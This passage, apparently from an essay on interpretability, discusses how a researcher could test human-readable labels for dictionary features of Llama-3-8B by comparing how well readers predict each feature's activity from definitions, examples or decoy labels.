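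Such tests are slow. The chess study needed four of the world's best players to test a few concepts each, while the dictionary for Llama-3-8B has 32,768 entries. A researcher could use the length of a decomposition to find candidate parts, then test labels for a sample of them. She could give some readers a new name with a definition, others a set of examples, and others the label of a different part, and compare how well each group predicts the part's activity and its effects. If readers consistently predict better with parts from shorter decompositions, she can rely more on length and test fewer labels. If a new word improves a model's predictions but not people's, she should record the part as unexplained, even though the word is a good code.
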